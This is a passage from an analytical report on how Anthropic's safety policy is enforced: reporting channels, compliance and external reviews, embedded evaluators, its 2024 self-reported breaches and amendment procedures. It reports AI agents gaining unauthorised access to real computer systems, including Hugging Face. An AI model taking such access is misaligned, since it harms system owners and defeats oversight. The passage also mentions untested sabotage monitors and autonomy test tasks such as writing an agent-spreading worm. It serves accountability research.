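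Even a working hotline is of limited use when senior managers already know about the problem, and these studies do not test that case. They mostly concern misconduct that senior managers did not know about and would have wanted to stop, such as theft or harassment by a supervisor. The engineer with the exempt cluster would be reporting a problem of this kind, and her report would probably succeed. An employee who believes that the chief executive and the RSO have wrongly approved a Risk Report would be telling them something they had already considered. AIWI advises insiders to ask, before they report, how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the problem. If management already knows, only the part of Anthropic's system that reaches the directors can help.

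### No route to government

Critics have asked since 2024 why Anthropic's reporting process ends inside the company. One suggested that the policy name officials, for instance at the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Commerce, to whom staff could report anonymously. An Anthropic employee replied that this was more a question for governments, since existing whistleblower programmes operate regardless of what a company allows, and that it was unclear why an agency would get involved in a voluntary commitment. The critic partly agreed, but was more concerned about national security risks that involved no broken commitment, and doubted that the existing programmes had staff who understood AI well enough to act on a warning.

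Version 3.4 still does not mention reporting to a government. OpenAI's policy confirms that staff may report to several agencies, including the SEC, the National Labor Relations Board and the California attorney general. Most of these enforce laws on other subjects. The SEC, for example, would have reason to act on an unmonitored cluster mainly if the company had misled its investors about it. The attorney general has a more direct role under California's law on frontier AI, which protects some employees who report serious safety risks. Anthropic could list the existing agencies in its own policy and promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports to them.

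## Compliance reviews and outside review

Employees can report only the breaches they notice. To find the rest, a company has to look for them or let someone else look. Anthropic has promised four kinds of check. Three are in the RSP, and the fourth, a separate promise from September 2026, is to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

| Check | Who does it | What they examine | When | What the public gets |
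|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Presumably Anthropic staff | Whether the company is carrying out the RSP | "Regularly" | Nothing promised |
| Procedural compliance review | A third party that Anthropic commissions | Whether Anthropic followed the RSP's main procedural commitments | About once a year | Nothing promised |
| External review | Outside experts approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The reasoning and redactions in one Risk Report | Under two conditions, or when the Trust asks | A written report, unless the Trust's request leads to a private review |
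| Embedded evaluation | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Models, internal systems and safety practices, within agreed limits | Continuing | The evaluators' reports, with some redactions |

Suppose a Risk Report states that automated monitors make sabotage by an AI agent very unlikely. An internal reviewer might notice that Anthropic published the report two weeks late. The annual compliance reviewer might ask for proof that the directors received it. An external reviewer might object that nobody had tested the monitors on a model that had information about them, and an embedded evaluator might be able to run that test.

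Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and lists it in its Transparency Hub as independent validation. The certifiers compare the company's management system with this general standard, which contains none of the RSP's promises, so the certificate doesn't replace any of the four checks.

### What the annual review can detect

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP limits the yearly review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Within that limit, a reviewer can compare dates, signatures and distribution lists with the policy's text to establish whether Anthropic published a Risk Report in the past six months, whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted version, and whether the Board got its quarterly updates on noncompliance. Some of these lapses would never be reported through the reporting channel, because an engineer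 on one team, for example, has no way of knowing that the Board did not get an update.

A compliance reviewer would probably miss a badly designed test, such as the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. If the files showed that staff had written up the assessment, colleagues had commented on it and both executives had made the decision, the reviewer would have recorded that Anthropic followed its procedure. METR found the survey's faults because it read the questions. In Bromley and Powell's terms, a procedural review can find a gap between policy and practice, but finding a gap between practice and purpose requires examining the substance.

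Vague wording also leaves more of a policy to judgement, which a procedural reviewer cannot easily check. Suppose Anthropic releases a model without a published analysis because the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does not consider it "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. The reviewer can confirm that the RSO made this decision and wrote down a reason. To call the decision wrong, she would have to assess the model, which is outside her remit.

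The review's narrow scope has advantages. An accounting or law firm could do the work without much knowledge of AI, and Anthropic could hardly dispute a finding that a document does not exist. Missing paperwork can also be an early sign of a more serious problem. But the review happens after the decisions it checks. If a reviewer discovers in October that the directors never saw a report on a model launched in February, customers will already have been using the model for eight months.

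Anthropic also leaves much of the annual review undefined. It does not list which procedural commitments are the "main" ones, so either the company or its reviewer has to choose. The RSP has detailed independence rules for the experts who review Risk Reports, but its only independence requirement for the annual reviewer is that it be a third party. It also does not require anyone to send the reviewer's findings to the Board or the Trust.

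### Two years without a published result

Anthropic first promised the annual review in October 2024. On that schedule, the first review was due around October 2025 and the second around October 2026. As of early December 2026, no result, reviewer's name or completion date appears to be public.

Anthropic may still have kept its promise, because it promised only to commission the reviews. Reviewers may have completed two of them and reported in private. Anthropic may also be running late, which the word "approximately" allows to some extent, or it may have commissioned none. An outsider cannot tell which of these happened, so a missed review would have very few consequences for the company. The promise therefore fails the exposure test, although the review may still influence staff who know that somebody will look at their files.

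Outside assessments of Anthropic's risk analysis are much easier to trace. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage and described the private evidence it had received, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that rest on private evidence, so readers know where they have to take its word.

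Oddly, Anthropic has allowed public criticism of its hardest judgements but disclosed nothing about a check on its paperwork. One likely reason is that METR writes for the public, while a commissioned reviewer normally reports to the client. A one-page disclosure naming the firm, the period it covered and the number of departures it found would be enough to show that the review took place.

Anthropic has promised a regular outside check of whether it follows its own procedures. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework appears to include one. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of models and safeguards, but only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

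### Designing a compliance review

Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed proposals for this kind of check in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They expect two main benefits. A company that expects a review is more likely to follow its framework, and people inside and outside the company gain some assurance that it does. But reviewers who hold sensitive information create a security risk, reviews cost money, and bad findings can damage the company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues think developers can partly reduce these problems by borrowing practices from other industries.

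The paper then poses six practical questions, compares possible answers to each, and suggests minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches. Anthropic answers few of these questions in its public commitment.

| Question from Homewood and colleagues | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Who could conduct the review? | A third party, with no further conditions |
| What information could the reviewer consider? | Not stated |
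| How could the reviewer assess compliance? | Against the "main procedural commitments", which Anthropic does not list |
| What could the company disclose? | Not stated |
| How could the findings guide development and deployment? | Not stated |
| When could reviews take place? | About once a year |

The question about development and deployment matters most for whether the review binds. If the reviewer found that Anthropic had skipped a required approval, the RSP would not oblige the company to act on the finding. Anthropic could promise, for example, to fix every serious problem the reviewer finds before its next major release, or to give the Board a written explanation of why it had not. Either promise would give the finding a consequence without letting the reviewer decide whether a model is safe.

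Disclosure is harder, because a company that has to publish every finding has a reason to hire a lenient reviewer and give her a narrow task. Anthropic could send the full report to the directors and trustees and publish a summary. Trustees who read both could then object if the summary was misleading.

### When external review is mandatory

An external reviewer of a Risk Report judges the report's substance. Anthropic must complete such a review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

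The RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so an executive who disagrees cannot prevent it. But no outsider has a say in whether the model is highly capable. A report on a model just below that threshold could therefore omit most of the evidence without making an external review compulsory. Anthropic is not known to have declared the threshold crossed, so METR's reviews were presumably voluntary. The Trust can request a review whether or not either condition is met, and this power is the main protection against an overly narrow reading of "highly capable".

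Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and considers it particularly important that they understand how such tests can mislead. Its rules on independence are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic also says that reviewers should not be teams whose success depends "entirely" on continuing to work with it and similar companies. Read literally, that condition would allow an organisation that earned 70% of its income from AI developers, even though it would have plenty of reason to stay on good terms with them.

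Anthropic may withhold from outside reviewers only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, although it may divide a report among several reviewers. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether its redactions are reasonable, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

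The timetable is the weak part. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, who receive it only after the executives have approved it. It then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. If the Board received a report on 2 June, the reviewers could receive it on 9 June and publish on 9 July, with the model in use throughout. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the Board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. A reviewer's objection could then still affect a vote.

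### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic commissions the annual reviewer. It also selects the external reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. The best evidence on how much such arrangements matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Over two years they studied 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. Each of these plants had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

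Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their emissions. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Firms that audited plants under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors don't fully explain the improvement.

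Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. More accurate reports made polluting riskier, since the regulator could fine a plant or close it.

The trial changed payment, selection and checking together, so it can't separate their effects. The regulator also had legal powers over the plants, while an outside reviewer of the RSP has no such powers over Anthropic. But the annual compliance review has the features of the old Gujarat system that the researchers removed. Anthropic picks the reviewer and presumably pays them, and nobody is known to check a sample of the work.

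External review of Risk Reports is better protected. The Trust can refuse a reviewer, and the reviewers publish under their own names. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Its reputation also depends on being candid, whereas few people outside Gujarat's industry would have heard of a pollution auditor who gave clients falsely favorable reports.

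Copying the Gujarat reform in full would be difficult, because random assignment means little when only a few organisations can assess the most advanced models. A more practical option is a shared fund that developers pay into according to their size, with an independent body appointing and paying the reviewers. That body could also ask a second firm to recheck a tenth of the records in each compliance review. Rechecking a judgement about catastrophic risk is harder, because a second reviewer has no instrument comparable to the probe an engineer uses to measure emissions in a chimney.

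A developer that chooses its own outside reviewers can exclude one. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before, and the decision caused concern among officials. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the RSP did not require it to give one.

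### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to keep reviewers from arriving late and seeing only what the company has written for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and committed Anthropic to doing so. He also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, and the company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessment.

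As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

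Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

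Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators with the least access carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 Risk Report.
- Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
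- METR has the highest level, with employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

The ban on model architecture shows why trade secrets are hard to separate from safety. An evaluator may want to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The model's architecture could be relevant to that question, but it is also among the things a competitor would most like to know.

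OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations and set out protocols on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

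| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds and chooses which staff to make available |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal for such assessments |
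| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training miss anything | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves in advance the models, documents and researchers it can see |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training and correcting unwanted behaviour | "Deep access"; mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot "much more restrictive" than employee-level access. An employee studying a safety problem can normally follow it across systems and ask whichever colleague knows the answer. An assessor who has to name the documents and people she needs in advance may never find a problem she did not already suspect. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of assessors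 and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but he too says the pilot does not meet the pledge. A few days later, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he concludes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is giving evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, largely because of intellectual property.

He is probably right about both, though the gap at Anthropic looks smaller. METR's review there excludes a short list of subjects, while OpenAI chooses what and whom Apollo and Transluce see.

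Even with generous access, outside reviewers need enough people and time to use it. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. The six people at Anthropic are staying much longer but also have far more to review.

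Embedded evaluators can learn of a problem before a launch. The annual reviewer cannot count on this, and neither can an external reviewer under the present timetable. No published term gives embedded evaluators the power to stop a launch. Their influence depends on whether executives would rather fix a problem than have METR report it, and so on whether METR can publish promptly. METR has asked developers for timely publication, private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Transluce announced its six-week pilot on 13 November, so its work will run until at least late December. The first real test of the terms at Anthropic would come if METR publicly disputed a redaction.

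## Anthropic's self-reported noncompliance of October 2024

On 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 of its safety policy took effect, Anthropic listed four ways in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of version 1.0, which had applied for just over a year. This is the fullest public account of a developer breaking its own safety framework. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable list.

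All four shortfalls concern the tests for dangerous abilities. Under version 1.0, these tests determined whether Anthropic could go on training a model.

| Rule in version 1.0 | What Anthropic did | Its explanation | Its view of the risk | Its remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months, as well as after each fourfold rise in effective compute | Finished its latest round of tests three days late | Staff used the time to get better results out of the models | Minimal | Defined the interval more clearly and lengthened it to six months |
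| Send changes to the policy through the Board; an appendix lists five placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Replaced the tasks without updating the policy | The policy was ambiguous about whether this needed an update, and the new tests were stronger | Minimal | Removed the ambiguity and promised to clarify others early |
| Test with close to the best known techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests | None, though an internal report had disclosed the gaps | Low risk of having substantially underestimated the models | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
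| Aim for tests that give warning a factor of six, in effective compute, before the dangerous level | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish this margin | Nobody could predict the margin with confidence, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions | Minimal while abilities grow fairly smoothly with scale | Dropped the fixed margin in favour of informal forecasts |

Anthropic was fairly strict with itself in drawing up this list. It could have left off the sixfold margin and the autonomy tasks, because in version 1.0 it had only "aimed" for the margin and had warned that the tasks would change.

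### How the four rules worked

The effective-compute rule covers models that have become bigger. But a model can also improve without much further training when staff find better prompts, connect it to new tools or fine-tune it. The three-month rule was meant to cover those improvements.

Anthropic called its old definition of the interval ambiguous but did not explain how. A likely explanation appears in the discussion of Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critique by a researcher who compares AI developers' commitments. One participant thought the old text required staff to finish each round within three months of finishing the previous one, which is awkward if nobody knows how long the tests will take. Version 2.0 instead made six months of accumulated improvements the signal for a new round, but Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether one was due.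 Stein-Perlman pointed out that if staff checked every two months, they could find at five and a half months that no round was due and not check again until seven and a half.

The five autonomy tasks were simplified versions of what a model would need to do to copy itself and survive on the internet. One task was to write a computer worm that would spread a language-model agent across a network of badly protected machines. Another was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service and steal customers' access keys. A third was to add an administration page to Flask, a free software package for building websites.

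Anthropic had some grounds for calling the rule on changing these tasks ambiguous. In the body of version 1.0, it defined the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy by the success rate on the tasks in the appendix. Updates needed Board approval, and Anthropic gave "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of an update. But in the appendix it called the tasks examples and placeholders, so staff could have concluded in good faith either that changing them needed Board approval or that it didn't.

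Stein-Perlman at first rejected the claim that the policy was ambiguous. He thought it had set a fixed threshold, which Anthropic later treated as only an early warning. He withdrew the criticism after another participant compared the texts and concluded that the threshold referred to a class of tasks, of which the five tasks were a sample.

The same participant also pointed out that five tasks are a very small sample. A model that can do 60% of all tasks of this kind is over the 50% threshold, but it would pass two or fewer of five randomly chosen tasks about 32% of the time, and the test would miss it. Anthropic counted one success in ten attempts as a pass, which makes the test more cautious and may compensate for this.

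The missing techniques concern elicitation, the work testers do to get a model to show what it can do. In chain-of-thought prompting, testers ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which often helps with multi-step problems. In best-of-N, they let it try the same problem N times and keep the best attempt. If a model answers a difficult question about a weapon correctly 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. An attacker who can recognise the right answer can also try repeatedly. The autonomy tasks already allowed ten attempts, so the gap was probably in other tests.

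Anthropic included the sixfold margin because it did not test models continuously. If a model scored just below the warning level, Anthropic could train it with up to four times as much effective compute before the next test. If the warning level really was a factor of six below the dangerous level, a margin of 1.5 would remain at that point. If it was only a factor of three below, the model could become dangerous before anybody tested it again.

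### Which shortfall could have hidden a dangerous ability

The three-day overrun lengthened the three-month interval by roughly 3%. If the late evaluations had found something alarming, Anthropic would have learned of it three days later.

The risk from a weak test can last indefinitely. The test produces a score that is too low, and the company relies on that score when it decides whether to train further, release the model or strengthen security. Nobody has a reason to check it, because the result seems reassuring. Meanwhile, anyone who uses the model can easily ask it to reason step by step. Careful tests finished three days late are therefore much safer than careless tests finished on time.

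Version 1.0 also treated under-elicitation as more serious than late testing. If it became clear that Anthropic had under-elicited a model already on sale, and that the model could pass the tests, Anthropic had promised to stop supplying it to new customers and to check existing uses for serious risks. It had set no comparable consequence for late testing.

Weak elicitation also reduces the buffer. Stein-Perlman quotes a footnote in version 2.0 in which Anthropic informally estimates that a year's improvements in techniques applied after training are worth a threefold increase in effective compute. If the techniques its testers left out were worth as much, a sixfold buffer would shrink to twofold. A model could then become dangerous after its compute had doubled, while the next test was not due until it had quadrupled. Anthropic did not say which domain lacked an established buffer, or whether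 its tests there also had weak elicitation.

Changing the autonomy tasks could also have hidden a warning. A model triggers the warning by passing the tasks, so harder tasks delay it. Anthropic says the new tests better measure work that takes an expert two to eight hours, but no published comparison lets outsiders check this.

Anthropic's claim that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation is low" drew the sharpest criticism, and Stein-Perlman did not believe it. In its earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had written that it expected it had substantially under-elicited the model, and that better fine-tuning and prompting might improve the model's abilities "quite substantially". A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team agreed that under-elicitation had been significant, but replied that the models were so far from the thresholds that better techniques were unlikely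 to take them across.

That reply is more convincing than the published statement. Anthropic had told the public that it had probably not underestimated its models by much, whereas its employee said that it had, but that this probably did not matter. Stein-Perlman agreed that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed the models over a threshold. Consistent with this, Anthropic was first unable to rule out the ASL-3 threshold for weapons in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. But that was only seven months after the disclosure, so the models' distance from the threshold excused weak tests only briefly.

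### Repairing bad rules or bending them

Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval, removed the ambiguity from the policy and dropped the fixed buffer. For the fourth, elicitation, it mainly promised to change its own conduct. But the minimum elicitation set in version 2.0 was basic fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. That list includes neither of the two techniques that Anthropic had admitted leaving out, although the general requirement to match a realistic attacker's resources should cover both.

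One reading is that these were sensible changes. Anthropic wrote version 1.0 before anyone had much experience testing models this way, and some of its rules turned out to be bad. In the policy's change log, Anthropic says that the three-month interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also says that the science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. Keeping a rule that a company cannot follow teaches its staff that breaking rules is normal, and it would be worse if they invented a number for the buffer to make the paperwork look complete.

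The other reading is that Anthropic loosened its rules to fit its practice. A three-day overrun could justify a week's grace, but Anthropic added three months. The first of the two lessons it drew from the review was that its policies needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 also removed the Responsible Scaling Officer's quarterly report on deficiencies to the Board and the Trust, the procedure best suited to catching the next lapse. On this view, staff learned that the company will relax a requirement if they miss it, and later rewrites of the policy would not have surprised them.

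The first reading fits the buffer better. Anthropic could not meet that requirement by trying harder, and it acknowledged that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. But the need for a margin remained, and a cautious company that cannot measure its margin could compensate by testing more often. Anthropic instead kept the fourfold trigger and loosened the calendar rule.

Both readings have some merit on the interval. Three months may well have been too short for good tests, and Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being. But the missed deadline does not support Anthropic's choice of six months in particular. Anthropic's argument rests on a year of experience, which outsiders know only from its own description.

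### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not disclose who found the shortfalls. It might have been the officer, the testing teams or an employee using the reporting channel. Stein-Perlman believed that the item on autonomy tasks responded to a problem he had already raised with people at the company. If so, Anthropic may have listed at least one of the four shortfalls because an outsider had read the documents closely.

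It is also unclear when the Board learned of the noncompliance. About four of the officer's quarterly reports on deficiencies would have fallen due before October 2024, and version 1.0 also required the officer to tell the Board and the Trust sooner about substantial failures. Yet in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called its October exercise the "first review" of its adherence to the policy. Perhaps the quarterly reports covered progress on implementing the policy without comparing the company's conduct with its text. Or perhaps they mentioned the shortfalls, and the directors accepted them. The directors may at least have known about the weak elicitation, because Anthropic had recorded it in an internal Capability Report and promised to share test results with them promptly.

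No outsider appears to have checked Anthropic's list of four shortfalls. In *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, an earlier forum discussion, a commenter had welcomed the company's aim of having its safety and security measures "validated publicly or by disinterested experts", but wondered what that would involve in practice. A year after listing the shortfalls, Anthropic (2025) published its pilot report on sabotage risk with reviews by METR, an outside group, and by its own stress-testing team, as a trial of a possible accountability process. It published no such reviews with the four shortfalls, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list is complete.

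The timing also softened the effect of the disclosure. Anthropic reported the breaches on the day it released the new policy, when most of the rules it had broken no longer applied. The announcement mentioned three of the four breaches, and the one concerning the buffer appeared only on a separate page of updates. Critics had a long new policy to read that day, and most of the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post was about whether version 2.0 was weaker or vaguer than its predecessor, with relatively little about the breaches. The announcement also reported the change of Responsible Scaling Officer but did not connect it to the review.

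Anthropic had good reason to publish the review with the revised policy, since a company would naturally review a policy before rewriting it, and readers of the new version should know how the old one failed. But it could have given readers the same information by publishing the review a month earlier, when the Board could still have received criticism of it before approving the new text.

### The case under the five tests

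The episode does not show whether anyone had a veto, because nobody is known to have objected to the late or weakened tests. Version 1.0 set out a detailed response for a model that scored too high, including a pause in training, but it mostly lacked consequences for a test that was late or badly done. The one relevant trigger, for under-elicited models, applied only once it was apparent that the model could pass, which staff could not know if they had not tried the better techniques.

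Anthropic does better on exposure than a sceptic would have predicted, because it volunteered the information, though the disclosure probably did it little harm. It does badly on amendment, because the public learned of the breaches on the same day that Anthropic replaced the rules it had broken. The Board had to approve the new text, but we do not know whether the directors discussed the shortfalls first.

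No decision to train, release or protect a model is known to have changed because of these four rules, but the rules did affect the work. A team that finishes three days late in a three-month cycle is evidently working to the deadline. Anthropic also complained that the three-month interval forced teams to favour frequency over quality, which is evidence that it changed their work, though for the worse.

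Anthropic compared its conduct with its policy closely enough to notice a three-day overrun, and it publicly admitted the overrun. The case can't show what the company does when following a rule would mean giving up a launch, because none of the four shortfalls involved that choice.

### What admitting a fault usually means

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has had a policy of reducing fines for companies that report their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own audits or compliance system, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. If it found the violation some other way, the agency can still cut that part by 75%. Since 2000, "promptly" has meant within 21 days, and companies normally have 60 days to correct the problem.

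In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) asked whether companies that report their own violations deserve leniency. They compared industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act that had done so with similar facilities that had not, before and after the reports. Regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a facility was policing itself, and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. The facilities that had reported violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so on average the regulators' trust was justified.

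This is the best evidence that Anthropic's disclosure is a good sign, but the comparison is imperfect. The facilities reported legal violations to an agency that could inspect and fine them. They also had to correct a violation by obeying the rule, and would have received no credit for raising their own emissions limits. Anthropic could correct most of its breaches by rewriting the rule.

Companies also tend to self-report minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported under the same policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more often concerned reporting than actual pollution. Two of Anthropic's four shortfalls, the late tests and the missing policy update, fit that pattern. The elicitation gap does not, because it affected what the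 company knew about its models. Its inclusion is the most persuasive sign that the review was sincere.

Disclosing a problem can also hurt a company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and disclose any material weakness. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) tested whether companies are penalized for failing to disclose such weaknesses. It studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Some had disclosed those weaknesses beforehand, and others had told investors that their controls were effective.

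Rice and colleagues found no evidence that companies that did not disclose weaknesses suffered greater penalties than those that did. Class-action lawsuits, management departures and auditor changes were more likely at the companies that disclosed, probably because managers who have admitted a weakness cannot later claim they did not know about it. Those companies may also have had worse problems to begin with, which statistical controls can only partly correct for.

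The finding makes Anthropic's candour more impressive, because a cautious lawyer would probably have advised the company to say less. If one of the models it tested in 2024 had later helped somebody commit an attack, its admission that the tests had lacked basic techniques would have been the first evidence used against the company.

A company can honestly admit a problem and still be wrong about whether it is over. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the US aviation regulator that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. Airlines that reported a violation and had stopped it could normally avoid a fine. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for about another week, on more than 1,400 flights, and a supervisor at the agency knew. Two of the agency's inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Anthropic says it now tracks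 elicitation gaps systematically. This is the only remedy that depends on its continuing conduct, so it most needs an outside check.

### Since October 2024

Anthropic has not published another list like the one from October 2024. Its public log of developments under the RSP recorded no further breaches up to late May 2026. Outsiders have alleged some. For example, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning an early promise when it released Claude Opus 4. Compliance may have improved after Anthropic loosened the rules and began tracking them better, or the company may now report its lapses only to the Board.

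METR's questions, not an internal review, exposed two other errors, the mistaken statement about training pressure in the 2025 sabotage report and the overstated survey result for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither was clearly a breach of the RSP, but both affected the evidence Anthropic used to judge its models, which makes them more like the elicitation gap than the late tests.

Anthropic has disclosed much more serious events outside this framework. On 30 July 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later described changes to its security and alignment work and said that it planned an independent review with METR. The four shortfalls of 2024 are not known to have harmed anyone outside the company, whereas in these incidents the models reached other people's systems. The number of RSP breaches Anthropic admits is therefore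 a poor measure of how safely it operates.

Since version 3.0, the obvious place for Anthropic to disclose further noncompliance has been the Risk Report, which must cover departures from the safeguards described in the previous report but need not cover broken procedural commitments. If the officer failed to send the Board a quarterly update, or the yearly compliance review never took place, Anthropic could publish a complete Risk Report without mentioning it.

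## Amending the policy instead of breaching it

In 2024 Anthropic fell short of four of its own requirements and then rewrote three of them. If it had rewritten those three a few months earlier, it would have had only one shortfall to report. Any company that writes its own rules can avoid a breach by amending them first, so the procedure for changing a safety framework matters as much as the promises in it.

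Under version 3.4 of the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, record the differences in a change log and keep the current version on its website.

Anthropic can amend any promise in the policy, including the amendment procedure itself. The Board can approve a change that the trustees oppose. The company does not have to explain a change, invite comments on it, or wait between publishing it and applying it.

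Suppose the hypothetical developer with the late test results had the same procedure. In the ten days between the laboratory's request and the launch, it could amend its rule to accept results after release, publish the change on 1 June and launch the same day without breaking any rule. The obstacles are the officer, who has to join in proposing the change, and the directors, who might ask why the change cannot wait until after the launch.

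### Three promises that Anthropic loosened

Three of Anthropic's eight amendments loosened promises about testing, security and pausing. The table gives Anthropic's description of each one from its updates page.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's description | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance | "Minor updates", with no mention of the dropped promise | Claude Opus 4 launched under ASL-3 52 days later |
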